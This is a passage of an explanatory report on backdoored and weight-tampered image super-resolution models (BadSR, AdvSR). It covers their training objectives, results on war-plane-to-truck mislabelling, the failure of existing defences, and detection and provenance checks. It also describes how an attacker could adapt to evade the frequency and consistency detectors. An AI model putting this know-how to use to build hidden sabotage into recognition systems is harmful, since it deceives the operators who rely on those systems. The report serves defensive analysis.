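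Testing the recogniser on the enhancer's output reveals only slightly more. With BadSR, one classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 to 4.1 points, depending on the enhancer. But its accuracy also differed by 2.6 points between two untampered enhancers in the same study, EDSR and ESRGAN, so an operator without a clean copy of the same enhancer would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

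Trying random patterns is also very unlikely to find the trigger, even though many variants of it may work. If each colour value in a 128×128 image can shift by up to 15 levels in either direction, the number of possible patterns has more than 73,000 digits.

### How known backdoor defences performed

Many backdoor defences look for a class that a classifier favours suspiciously, so they do not work on enhancers, which have no classes. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried more general methods. Reducing the number of brightness levels in the input barely weakened the backdoor, and compressing the input harmed normal output more than it harmed the attack. After they retrained infected denoisers on a set of clean images a tenth the size of the original training set, the triggered output still matched the attacker's picture with an SSIM of at least 0.998.

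STRIP is a detection method that lays other pictures over an incoming image and checks whether the output stays suspiciously similar. An adapted version failed to distinguish triggered images from clean ones, because the overlay destroyed the faint trigger and the enhancer then behaved normally.

Guo and colleagues applied two of these methods to the poisoned training images. They measured the attack's success rate as the share of enhanced images in which a separate classifier detected features of the target picture. Reducing the brightness levels left the success rate at 70% or more for every enhancer. JPEG compression gradually weakened the attack, substantially so for ESRGAN, but strong compression also removes detail that a super-resolution model needs to learn.

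The most effective measure in either study was to train the recogniser on perturbed images. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the attack's success rate fell to 36–46% for classifiers and 45–60% for detectors. Normal performance also fell by about 3 points, and the backdoor remained in the enhancer.

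## Super-resolution models with the attack built into their weights

An attacker who cannot reach the live images can still tamper with the enhancer's parameters before the operator installs it. This is called a model-weight attack, and AdvSR is the Oak Ridge team's method for it. The attacker publishes a rigged super-resolution model, or alters a genuine one before it reaches the operator, and needs no access afterwards.

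Unlike a backdoor, this manipulation needs no trigger. If the attacker chose war planes, the enhancer alters every picture of a war plane to mislead the recogniser. The attacker can't limit the deception to one day or one airfield, and an operator who tests the enhancer on labelled pictures of war planes will see the errors.

According to the ORNL staff profile *Emma J Reid*, the laboratory gave Reid an early-career award in its 2025 budget year to study how trustworthy AI is in super-resolution. In October 2025, Reid and colleagues reported four attempts to build a super-resolution model with a built-in attack. Only the last worked. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues then tested that method on three super-resolution models, in a paper that appeared in February 2026 and in conference proceedings in March. Both studies used ordinary photographs from ImageNet.

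### Why three earlier attempts failed

All the experiments used the same pipeline. The team slightly blurred a sharp photograph *x* and kept every second pixel in each direction to produce the small image *y*. The enhancer *M* enlarged *y* to the original size, and the recogniser *f* labelled the result. The attacker has to train *M* so that *M(y)* still looks like *x* but makes *f* mislabel it.

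In its first attempt, the team computed a separate perturbation for each sharp training photograph and trained the enhancer to reproduce the perturbed version. The perturbations were faint and fooled the recogniser with high confidence, but the enhancer did not learn to produce them. Enhancer training normally uses no class labels, so the model could not learn when to add a perturbation or which one.

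Averaging may also have played a part. Suppose two photographs contain almost the same patch of sky, and the perturbation raises a pixel there by 3 levels in one photograph and lowers it by 3 in the other. If training penalises squared error and the enhancer can't distinguish the two cases, it minimises the error by applying the average of the two changes, which is zero.

For the second attempt, the team added one fixed pattern to every training photograph, so there was nothing to cancel out. The enhancer learned this pattern and, as described above, accuracy fell to 62% across all classes. The team had aimed for a pattern that would change the label of more than 90% of images, so the enhancer probably reproduced a weaker version of it.

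In the third attempt, the team left the pictures alone and changed what the training rewards. The enhancer had to minimise

$$p_s\big(M(y)\big)+\lambda\,\lvert x-M(y)\rvert$$

Here *p<sub>s</sub>* is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the source class *s*. The second term measures how far the output is from the sharp photograph, and λ sets the weight of this term. The enhancer hid the source class, but accuracy on the other classes collapsed too.

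The formula allows this because it does not include the other classes. For example, the recogniser might rate a photograph of a bus as 90% bus, 9% truck and 1% war plane. If the enhancer changes the picture so that the ratings become 10% bus, 90% truck and 0% war plane, the first term improves from 0.01 to 0, even though the bus is now labelled a truck.

Researchers had already seen the same problem with fixed perturbations added directly to images. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) computed such perturbations to make a recogniser mistake one chosen class for another. When their objective did not protect the remaining classes, the recogniser assigned the target label to 74.5% of images from those classes on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10. With protection, the ImageNet figure was about 16% in the main tests, which covered more pairs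 of classes.

*CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) attacked 5 of the 100 classes in a collection of very small photographs. Without protection for the other classes, accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on the attacked classes and by 54 points on the rest. Adding protection reduced these drops to 49 and 17 points, which made the attack more selective but also weaker.

### The objective that worked

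For the fourth attempt, Reid and colleagues gave every training image a label that the attacker wants the recogniser to report. For a source-class image, this is the target class *t*, and for any other image it is the true class:

$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}t & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to the source class } s\\ \text{the true class of } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The enhancer then learns to minimise a sum of two terms:

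$$-\log p_{\ell(x)}\big(M(y)\big)\;+\;\lambda\,D\big(x,M(y)\big)$$

The first term is small when the recogniser is confident in the label the attacker wants. Suppose the source class is war planes and the target class is trucks. If the recogniser gives an enhanced war plane a 2% probability of being a truck, the term is 3.9, and at 90% it is 0.1. For a bus, the same term is small when the recogniser is confident in the label "bus", so causing the bus to be labelled a truck makes the score worse.

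The second term, *D*, measures the difference between the enhanced picture and the sharp original. In the 2025 report, it compares pixel values. The 2026 paper also compares a separate network's internal responses to the two pictures, much like the LPIPS score, which favours outputs that also look right to people.

During training, the attacker runs each enhanced picture through a copy of the recogniser and calculates which changes to the enhancer's parameters would lower the sum. The recogniser's parameters stay fixed. The attacker needs white-box access to the recogniser for this calculation, but only until training ends. Afterwards the enhancer runs without the copy and receives no label for what a picture shows. It must therefore have learned to respond to visual features of war planes, even though its only output is a picture.

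The two terms conflict because any change that fools the recogniser also moves the picture away from the original. A larger λ keeps the picture more faithful but weakens the attack. The attacker can test several values on the copy of the recogniser before publishing anything.

The idea of training a network to produce misleading images predates AdvSR. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to change an image slightly so that a fixed classifier reports a class of the attacker's choice. The attacker runs those networks, whereas the victim runs an AdvSR model because it also performs super-resolution. An AdvSR model therefore has to leave most classes unaffected to avoid suspicion.

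### The first result, with 43 classes

The 2025 experiment used SwinIR, a public super-resolution model, and a recogniser with 40 vehicle classes and three unrelated classes (shark, strawberry and triceratops). The attack's source class was war planes and its target class was trailer trucks.

The enhancer learned to mislead the recogniser well before it had learned to restore fine detail. Reid and colleagues therefore tested two versions from the same training run, an early one with the strongest attack and a later one with the best image quality. There were 50 war planes in the test:

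| What the recogniser saw | Labelled war plane | Labelled trailer truck | Labelled something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sharp photographs | 41 (82%) | 9 wrong in total | (included at left) |
| Output of the early version | 5 (10%) | 18 (36%) | 27 (54%) |
| Output of the later version | 18 (36%) | 14 (28%) | 18 (36%) |

Both versions hid war planes better than they disguised them as trucks. In each case, more than half of the wrong labels were something other than the target class. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants fewer war planes reported, but it would be a problem for one who wants the false labels to be believed, because a mix of odd labels could attract attention.

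The later version's changes were much fainter than the colour distortions of the early one, but still visible on close inspection.

The war planes account for about 1.7 points of the early version's 2.7-point drop in overall accuracy, so the other 42 classes lost about one point each on average. This supports the claim that the damage was largely confined to one class.

The 2025 report does not compare its results with those of an untampered enhancer, so super-resolution itself may have caused some of the errors. It probably caused few, because in the later experiments the recogniser misclassified at most 12% of war planes after normal enhancement.

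### Three enhancers, with 5 and 20 classes

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues made this comparison by training two copies of each enhancer on the same photographs, one with the attack and one with only the fidelity term. The enhancers were SRCNN (an early, simple network), EDSR (a deeper one) and SwinIR. The recognisers were two versions of YOLOv11, a model from the Ultralytics package. One distinguished 5 classes and the other 20, of which 19 were vehicles. War planes were again the source class and trailer trucks the target class.

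In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the untampered enhancer and the second for the rigged one.

| Classes | Enhancer | War planes read as trucks | War planes misread as anything | Accuracy on other classes | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SRCNN | 4% → 82% | 4% → 82% | 98.5% → 97.0% | 26.6 → 26.0 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.15 → 0.26 |
| 5 | EDSR | 4% → 68% | 4% → 68% | 98.0% → 97.5% | 27.5 → 26.3 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.21 |
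| 5 | SwinIR | 4% → 80% | 4% → 80% | 98.0% → 98.0% | 27.3 → 27.6 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| 20 | SRCNN | 0% → 24% | 12% → 40% | 89.9% → 84.7% | 26.1 → 23.4 | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.35 |
| 20 | EDSR | 0% → 14% | 10% → 34% | 90.1% → 87.8% | 26.9 → 20.3 | 0.85 → 0.51 | 0.13 → 0.48 |
| 20 | SwinIR | 0% → 26% | 10% → 60% | 90.3% → 85.4% | 26.1 → 20.6 | 0.84 → 0.48 | 0.12 → 0.51 |

With five classes, the recogniser labelled every war plane it got wrong as a truck, and the other classes lost at most 1.5 points. The attack was far more selective than the fixed patterns of Benz and colleagues, probably because an enhancer can change each picture differently.

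The tampered SwinIR also matched the untampered version on PSNR and SSIM, and was only slightly worse on LPIPS. An operator who judged it by these scores would have no reason to reject it, though its output contained faint artefacts along edges and in plain backgrounds.

Accuracy on the other classes excludes the class under attack, so it makes the enhancer look safer than it would in an operator's test. In the five-class test, which had 50 pictures of each class, accuracy across all classes with SwinIR fell from 97.6% to 82.4%, which an operator would notice. In the 20-class test, it fell from 90.3% to 83.1%. The attack stays hidden if the operator measures only image quality, or if the test set contains few war planes.

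With 20 classes, the attack was weaker and much easier to see. Between 14% and 26% of war planes were classified as trucks, and between 34% and 60% were given a wrong label of any kind. SwinIR's typical error per pixel rose from about 13 brightness levels to about 24. The rigged enhancers visibly distorted colours, but the overall scene remained recognisable.

The team concludes that SwinIR is the easiest of the three to attack and suggests that its richer internal features make the behaviour easier to encode. The evidence for the conclusion is mixed. With five classes, SRCNN disguised one more war plane than SwinIR did, although it damaged the pictures more. With 20 classes, SwinIR caused the most errors but also had the worst SSIM and LPIPS scores.

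The team also tested only one rigged model per setting, on 50 war planes, so each plane accounts for two percentage points. A measured rate of 82% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 69% to 90%, and the gap between SRCNN and EDSR may be partly due to chance.

### Does the attack get harder with more classes?

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the weaker result with 20 classes. The larger recogniser may be more robust, or the two terms may be harder to balance when the source class makes up a smaller share of the training images. That share was 20% with five classes and 5% with 20 classes.

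In the 2025 experiment, the attack was about as effective with 43 classes as with 20, so more classes don't always protect the recogniser. With 43 classes, war planes made up only about 2% of the training images, yet the later version of the SwinIR model caused the recogniser to label 28% of war planes as trucks and to make errors on 64%. With 20 classes, the figures were 26% and 60%. The 2025 team described the changes in the later version as subtle.

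The balance between the two terms may explain more of the 20-class result than the number of classes does. For that test, the team reduced the weight on image fidelity to make up for the smaller share of war planes, and this reduction probably caused part of the visible damage. An attacker with more time to tune the training might get a better result, so the 20-class figures aren't necessarily the limit of what is possible.

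### From ImageNet to a working system

The 2026 paper presents its vehicle classes as a stand-in for traffic monitoring and satellite reconnaissance and argues that such systems usually distinguish few categories. The number of classes is reasonable, but the images are very different. A typical ImageNet photograph shows a vehicle from the ground, large and near the centre. In a 30 cm satellite image, a 4.5 m car is seen from above and is 15 pixels long, so a super-resolution model with a built-in attack has far fewer pixels in which to hide a change.

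Roadside and satellite systems also tend to use detectors, which must find an object before labelling it, whereas the Oak Ridge recognisers were classifiers that gave each whole picture one label. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues say their method could be extended to other tasks by redefining the first term, but they did not test this.

The closest evidence from relevant images comes from attacks that use fixed perturbations. Benz and colleagues attacked ten pairs of classes in EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images with land-cover labels such as "river" and "highway". On average, the recogniser gave the target label to more than 94% of source-class images, but also to about 30% of the others. On German traffic signs, the attack on one pair worked every time and affected less than 2% of the other signs. These results show that recognisers for overhead and road images are open to attacks on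 a single class, but not whether an enhancer can learn to carry out such an attack on small vehicles.

The low-resolution images were also artificial. The enhancers were trained and run on images with the same mild blur and twofold reduction, while a real camera adds noise, motion blur and compression. An enhancer may restore unfamiliar images less well, and the attack built into it may weaken too. Later processing could also interfere with the attack. In the Hsinchu traffic system, ordinary resizing shrinks the super-resolved frame before recognition, which might remove some of the attack's fine changes. An attacker could probably compensate by including the resizing step when training the enhancer.

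Both studies used only one source class and one target class. The team chose war planes and trucks because they look very different, which makes a successful disguise a more convincing demonstration. A missile launcher already resembles a truck, so disguising it as one might need a smaller change. The choice of pair affects how often fixed perturbations succeed. When Benz and colleagues tried ten pairs of ImageNet classes on one recogniser, the success rate ranged from 62% to 94%.

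### An unknown recogniser and later retraining

The biggest unanswered question about a model published by a stranger is whether its attack transfers, meaning that it works on a recogniser it was not trained against. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues tested each enhancer only on the recogniser used to train it. Their 5-class and 20-class recognisers started from the same public model and differed only in the final layer, so running each enhancer with the other recogniser would have been an easy first check, but the paper reports no such test.

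Results with other methods suggest that transfer would be uneven. Zhang and colleagues used one recogniser to compute patterns that attack only aircraft classes, then tried the patterns on other recognisers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the recognisers lost.

| Pattern computed on | Tested on | Loss on aircraft | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | ResNet152 | 78.7 | 16.1 |
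| ResNet152 | VGG16 | 54.7 | 25.4 |
| VGG16 | VGG16 | 69.3 | 17.7 |
| VGG16 | VGG19 | 40.0 | 14.1 |
| VGG16 | ResNet152 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

A pattern made on ResNet152 still did much damage to VGG16, but it was less selective there and therefore easier to notice. The attack failed almost completely when transferred from VGG16 to ResNet152. It transferred fairly well between VGG16 and VGG19, which have similar designs. *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* (2018) reports that the images produced by Baluja and Fischer's networks were not found to transfer to other classifiers.

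An AdvSR attacker who doesn't know which recogniser the operator uses could train the enhancer against several at once, though this would add requirements to an objective that was already hard to satisfy with 20 classes.

The team did not test whether the attack survives if the operator retrains the enhancer on clean images. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, backdoors survived such retraining almost intact, but there is reason to expect a different result for AdvSR. Clean images never contain a backdoor's trigger, so retraining on them doesn't penalise the backdoor. An AdvSR enhancer, however, alters ordinary pictures of war planes, so every such picture in the new training set would push it back towards the correct output. If the operator's images contain no war planes, the correction may be much weaker. Retraining would also have little error to correct in the five-class SwinIR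 model, because its changes are subtle and its PSNR was already as good as the untampered model's.

In September 2026 the Oak Ridge team stated that a refined version of AdvSR handles more classes and is harder to see. These changes would address the two main weaknesses of the 20-class experiment, and the 43-class result makes the claim plausible, but the team was still testing on ordinary photographs. The details are hard to check because Reid's ORNL profile listed only the March 2026 paper in late November. A fuller account may exist elsewhere, since the profile also omitted the October 2025 report.

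## Testing an enhancement model and its output for tampering

Operators can test an enhancer before they install it and keep checking its output afterwards. Average image quality and overall accuracy are not enough to detect tampering, because an attack on a single class may barely change them.

Quality scores are a weak guide to recognition even without an attacker. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Li, Chai et al., 2026) tested 270 combinations of enhancer, task and recogniser on satellite images, with tasks such as mapping land cover. Recognisers often did no better with enhancers that had a better PSNR or SSIM, and sometimes the correlation was negative. The enhancers enlarged every image about 17-fold, far more than a 15 cm satellite product requires, so the scores may be more informative for such products. An operator still has to run the recogniser to find out how an enhancer affects recognition.

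### Counting errors in each class

An acceptance test can check one class at a time. The operator enhances labelled images of war planes, for example, runs the recogniser on them and rejects the enhancer if there are too many errors. Suppose the recogniser misreads 4% of war planes after a clean enhancer and 82% after a tampered one, as it did with SRCNN in the five-class Oak Ridge experiment. Ten test images then produce 0.4 errors on average with the clean model and 8.2 with the tampered one, so three errors are a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If errors are independent and each image has an error probability of *p*, the chance of an alarm is

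$$P(\text{alarm})=\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{10-k}$$

For the clean model this is 0.6%, the false-alarm rate. The tampered model escapes with fewer than three errors only 0.004% of the time.

An operator who tests twenty classes this way has a 12% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to four errors cuts that to 0.9%, and the test still almost never misses the attack. Weaker attacks require more images. In the 20-class experiment, the recogniser misread 10% of war planes after the clean EDSR model and 34% after the rigged one, and ten images aren't enough to separate those rates reliably:

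| Error rate, clean and tampered | Images of the class | Alarm at | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 82% | 10 | 3 errors | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 4% and 82% | 10 | 4 errors | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% and 34% | 10 | 3 errors | 7% | 28% |
| 10% and 34% | 50 | 11 errors | 0.9% | 2.3% |

The wrong labels are also worth recording. A single wrong label that keeps recurring is more suspicious than a mixture, although some classes are easy to confuse without any attack.

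The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but ten frames of the same lorry provide little more evidence than one. It also assumes that the operator's classes match the attacker's. If the attack affects only one type of aircraft, and that type makes up a fifth of the aircraft images, the error rate for aircraft rises only from 4% to about 20%. A ten-image test that raises an alarm at three errors would then miss the attack 69% of the time.

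Every class needs its own test, including those the operator has few pictures of, such as missile launchers. The test must use the operator's own recogniser and the same resizing steps as the working system. AdvSR fits its changes to one recogniser, so an enhancer might pass a test with a different one and still fail in use. An operator who replaces the recogniser should therefore repeat the test. The test would still miss a backdoor unless it included the backdoor's trigger.

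### Shrinking the enhanced image again

A consistency test needs neither labels nor a sharp reference, so it can run on every live image. The operator shrinks the enhanced image to its original size and compares it with the image that went in. Aybar, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Benchmark for Optical Remote Sensing Image Super-Resolution*, include this test in a set of checks for satellite enhancers. With *A* again standing for the operation that shrinks the image, a simple measure of inconsistency is

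$$r=\sqrt{\text{mean of }\big(A\,M(y)-y\big)^2}$$

The result is in brightness levels, and 0 means a perfect match.

The test detects crude changes. One of the three enhancers that Aybar and colleagues compared significantly altered brightness and colour and moved objects by more than one 10 m pixel, although nobody had tampered with it. The test would probably also detect the colour distortions of the early AdvSR models. A backdoor that replaces the whole picture with an unrelated one would probably show up too, as soon as an attacker used the trigger.

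Finer changes can cancel out. Suppose the original image has a pixel of brightness 100, and an honest enhancer turns it into the first block below. A tampered enhancer adds the second block, which gives the third:

$$\begin{pmatrix}120&80\\120&80\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}34&-26\\-26&34\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}154&54\\94&114\end{pmatrix}$$

If the test shrinks the image by averaging, it gets 104 instead of 100 and registers a difference of 4. The attacker can remove this difference by subtracting 4 from every pixel:

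$$\begin{pmatrix}150&50\\90&110\end{pmatrix}$$

The average is now exactly 100, but every pixel differs from the untampered output by 30 levels. The test constrains only the average of each block, so an attacker can still choose most of the new pixel values.

In *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling*, Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah (2026) measured how much of an untampered enhancer's error a consistency test would miss. They used satellite tiles with 50 cm pixels from Thailand, Indonesia and India, and split each enhancer's error into a part that changes the block averages and a part that cancels out within each block. At least 99.7% of the squared error was in the second part, which the test can't detect.

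The share is so high partly because the researchers shrank the images themselves with a known, noise-free method, which makes it easy for an enhancer to get the averages right. They warn that the share may differ for real images. The operator of a real camera doesn't know exactly how the optics blurred the scene, so has to tolerate larger differences before raising an alarm.

A low score also doesn't prove that the detail is real. In the same study, even the true sharp scenes scored 0.29 levels because of rounding. At twofold enlargement, four small enhancers scored between 0.20 and 0.31, while bicubic interpolation, a fixed formula that learns nothing from training images, scored 1.99. At fourfold enlargement, bicubic interpolation scored 2.29 and ESRGAN, a generative network that produces much more false detail, scored 2.40. A threshold strict enough to reject ESRGAN would probably also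 reject the harmless formula.

Developers can build consistency with the input into the enhancer. ESA Φ-lab, a research group at the European Space Agency, does something similar with its enhancer for Sentinel-2 images, whose last layer forces the broad patterns of light and dark to match the input. In experiments by Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah, a layer that corrected every block average did not lower PSNR. This protects measurements of brightness, but an attacker could add the same layer to a rigged enhancer and pass the test. The attack might be weaker, but the attacker would keep most of the freedom to change pixels.

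*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) gives the general mathematical reason for the blind spot. It proves that an enhancer whose outputs are realistic and consistent with the input can wrongly add a detail only if the detail almost disappears when the image shrinks. It also gives an upper limit on the detail's size, which depends on how different two realistic scenes can be while producing nearly the same small image. An operator can estimate this limit from example scenes without knowing the true sharp image.

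The limit could help rule out large invented objects, such as an aircraft that covers many pixels of the original image. It gives little protection against AdvSR, because a perturbation far smaller than an aircraft can change a recogniser's label. The researchers tested their method on medical scans, handwritten digits and satellite images, but not on tampered enhancers.

Before installation, testers can run a stronger test if they have a sharp reference image. Aybar and colleagues use pairs of satellite images taken on the same day, one at low resolution and one at high resolution, and classify each enhanced pixel as an improvement, an omission or a hallucination. Of the three enhancers they compared, the two generative ones hallucinated more and the third left out more detail. Such a test can find false detail that cancels out when the image is shrunk, but it doesn't show whether the recogniser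 would give a wrong label.

### A detector based on spatial frequencies

AdvSR also leaves statistical traces in the enhanced pictures. In September 2026, Reid and colleagues presented a detector that looks for these traces and needs no access to the recogniser. It converts each enhanced image to greyscale and applies a Fourier transform. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine edges and texture. The detector sorts the waves into 256 frequency bands and calculates the average power in each:

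$$\text{PSD}(r_k)=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(u,v)\in S_k}\lvert X(u,v)\rvert^2$$

*X*(*u*,*v*) is the strength of one wave, and *S<sub>k</sub>* is the set of waves in band *k*. XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, uses the 256 averages to classify the picture as the output of a clean or a tampered enhancer.

The team trained and tested the detector on ordinary photographs from five ImageNet classes, enhanced by clean and rigged versions of SRCNN, EDSR and SwinIR. One measure was AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random tampered picture a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The last column of the table shows the detector's results on a type of enhancer that was missing from its training.

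| Enhancer tested | Trained on the same type: accuracy, AUC | Trained on all three types: accuracy, AUC | Trained on the other two types: accuracy, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 84.5%, 0.926 | 85.6%, 0.934 | 50.0%, 0.564 |
| EDSR | 97.0%, 0.997 | 98.5%, 1.000 | 96.6%, 0.999 |
| SwinIR | 96.2%, 0.997 | 96.2%, 0.995 | 86.4%, 0.936 |

When the detector was trained and tested on the same type of enhancer, its average AUC was 0.973. But when SRCNN was left out of training, the detector classified every tampered SRCNN picture as clean. Its accuracy was still 50% because half of the pictures were clean. Its AUC was 0.564, so its scores hardly separated tampered pictures from clean ones, and a different alarm threshold would not have helped much.

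Tampered EDSR and SwinIR models produced much more power at the highest frequencies than clean ones did, whereas the tampered SRCNN model produced less at most of them. A detector trained only on EDSR and SwinIR therefore learns to treat extra fine detail as the sign of an attack, which pictures from the tampered SRCNN model lack. Adding SRCNN to the training solved the problem, but an operator can't do this for an attack or enhancer design that nobody has studied. The operator would also have to create tampered examples for the training.

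The results for EDSR and SwinIR suggest that the rigged models left traces in pictures of classes other than war planes. War planes were one of five classes, so if the test images were split evenly among them, a detector that recognised only tampered war planes would have been right about 60% of the time. Accuracy for these two models was much higher. An operator might therefore detect an attack on missile launchers without having any pictures of them. The operator could also combine the results for hundreds of pictures to judge the enhancer as a whole, which would average out random mistakes but not a systematic one like the SRCNN failure.

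An enhancement model can add extra fine detail even if nobody has tampered with it. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah tested two untampered enhancers on satellite images. At frequencies too high for the original image to record, the output of ESRGAN, a generative model, had about five times as much power as that of a small non-generative one. Reid and colleagues did not test their detector on generative enhancers, and a detector that has learned to associate fine detail with tampering might raise false alarms on them.

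An attacker who knows about the detector could train the enhancer to avoid leaving these traces. AdvSR already balances the false label against image quality, and the attacker could add a penalty for any difference between the output's frequency pattern and a clean enhancer's. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues listed this kind of frequency control among their plans for making the attack harder to notice.

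The detector uses only the power in each band, not where the detail is in the picture. A mirror image, for example, has the same 256 averages as the original. An attacker could therefore change a picture in many ways without changing the averages, though it is unclear how much keeping them fixed would weaken the attack. Reid and colleagues expect a detector that uses low, middle and high frequencies to be more robust, but they have not tested one against an attacker who adapts to it.

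### Detecting manipulated satellite images

Detectors for manipulated satellite images have a similar problem with unfamiliar attacks. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) compared 20 neural-network designs at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. They included general image models, models already trained on satellite images, and vision-language models. Each had to decide whether an image was authentic and, if not, which kind of manipulation it contained. Knowing the kind can help an analyst decide what to check next.

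The benchmark covers pictures altered by generative AI, small pixel perturbations and adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns designed to mislead a recogniser. The models generally recognised generated content and patches well when the test images resembled the training images. They struggled most to distinguish authentic images from subtly perturbed ones. They also performed worse on new variants of the manipulations and on images from other sources, so the researchers caution that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee reliable screening in practice.

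The output of a well-made AdvSR model probably most resembles the subtle perturbations, which these detectors handle worst. Detection could be harder still if every image in a collection has passed through the same enhancer, because the operator then has no untouched images for comparison. The benchmark does not include tampered enhancers, so it gives only indirect evidence about them.

### Retraining, pruning and guaranteed stability

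An operator who suspects an enhancer has been tampered with might retrain it on clean images instead of replacing it. Such retraining did not remove Jiang and colleagues' backdoors, and its effect on AdvSR is unknown.

Pruning removes parts of a network that are rarely active on clean images, in the hope that a backdoor depends on them. Guo and colleagues note that researchers have developed pruning and retraining mainly for classifiers and have hardly explored either for super-resolution. There appears to be no published test of pruning on a tampered super-resolution model. Pruning also seems poorly suited to AdvSR, because the attack works on ordinary pictures of the source class. If the clean images used for pruning include that class, the parts responsible for the attack will be active, so pruning may leave them in place.

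Some researchers design enhancers with a mathematical limit on how strongly they can react to a change in the input. For an enhancer with a limit of *L*,

$$\lVert M(y+\delta)-M(y)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The sharpening filter described earlier turned an error of 3 into one of 15, so its *L* is at least 5. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, built a denoiser whose *L* is below 1, so it can never amplify a perturbation. They limited amplification in each of its 30 layers separately, since a chain of layers that don't amplify changes can't amplify them either. The denoiser came closer to the quality of unrestricted networks than earlier designs with such a guarantee, but did not match it.

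Sharp super-resolution makes a low limit harder to achieve. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) proves that, for an enhancer that always gives the same output for the same image, *L* must rise as the output becomes more realistic and more consistent with the input. Two very different sharp scenes can produce almost identical small images, so an enhancer that restores both correctly must turn a tiny difference into a large one. In the satellite experiments by Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah, ordinary learned enhancers amplified differences caused by noise or compression by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, while bicubic interpolation reduced them.

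A low *L* limits only how much the enhanced picture can change. A perturbation that passes through at its original strength may still fool the recogniser, so the operator would need a separate guarantee for the recogniser. A low *L* also gives no protection against tampered weights, because an enhancer that returned the same picture of a truck for every input would have an *L* of 0, the lowest possible value.

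## Provenance checks on models and images

Tests of an enhancer's behaviour can miss attacks that nobody thought to test for. A provenance check establishes where a model or image came from and whether anyone has changed it since. It compares files bit by bit, so it detects subtle changes as reliably as crude ones.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 256 bits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different hashes. The same file always has the same hash, but changing one pixel value in an image file from 100 to 101 flips about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

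An operator who knows the correct hash of an image enhancer can hash the downloaded file and compare the results. A match proves that the file is the one originally hashed, but not who made it. Capella Space, an American radar-satellite company, gives its customers a file of hashes for checking their images. Customers download this file from the same web console as the images, so an intruder who could replace an image there could probably replace its hash too.

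A digital signature deals with this problem by using two keys. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. In a simplified version of RSA, a long-established signature method, the publisher turns the hash *h* into a signature *s*, and the user reverses the calculation:

$$s=h^{d}\bmod n\qquad\qquad s^{e}\bmod n=h$$

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The private key is *d*, and the public key consists of *n* and *e*. With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a hash of 5 gives the signature 14, because 5⁷ mod 33 = 14. The user computes 14³ mod 33, gets 5 and compares it with the hash of the received file. If someone has changed the file and its hash is now 6, the check fails.

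To forge a signature for the changed file, an attacker needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by *n*. When *n* is 33, trial and error soon finds the answer, 30, but real keys are far too long for trial and error to work. The instructions for *trace cli*, a signing tool for European satellite data, use an *n* of 4,096 bits, or about 1,230 digits.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. To find out who that was, the user needs a certificate, in which an organisation the user already trusts confirms whose key it is. A self-signed certificate, in which the key's owner vouches for the key, doesn't help a user who has no other way to confirm who owns the key. Anyone who steals the private key can make signatures indistinguishable from genuine ones.

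### An enhancer from training to deployment

When a company trains an image enhancer that a city will install on its roadside computers, the first files to check are the training images. The US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends that anyone who publishes a dataset as a list of web addresses attach a hash to every item. The developer then discards any download that doesn't match its hash and signs the whole collection.

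Checking downloaded images against the publisher's hashes stops an attack in which someone buys expired web addresses from a dataset's list and puts different images there. The agencies estimate that about $1,000 often buys enough of a dataset to poison it effectively, and as little as $60 in one case. The check doesn't help if the images were already poisoned when the publisher computed the hashes, as they would be if a BadSR attacker had contributed to the collection.

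Under the guidance, developers should also store permanently resized or cropped images as new entries and document the change. This could reveal resizing attacks on training data, because an inspector could look at the small image the model learns from. However, temporary changes are exempt, and training software often resizes images only as it loads them.

A model can be compromised even when its training images are clean. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an attack that manipulates the random choices made during training so that the model does worse on selected classes. A complete record of the training images would not reveal this attack. NIST adds that the randomness in training makes it harder to verify the training program.

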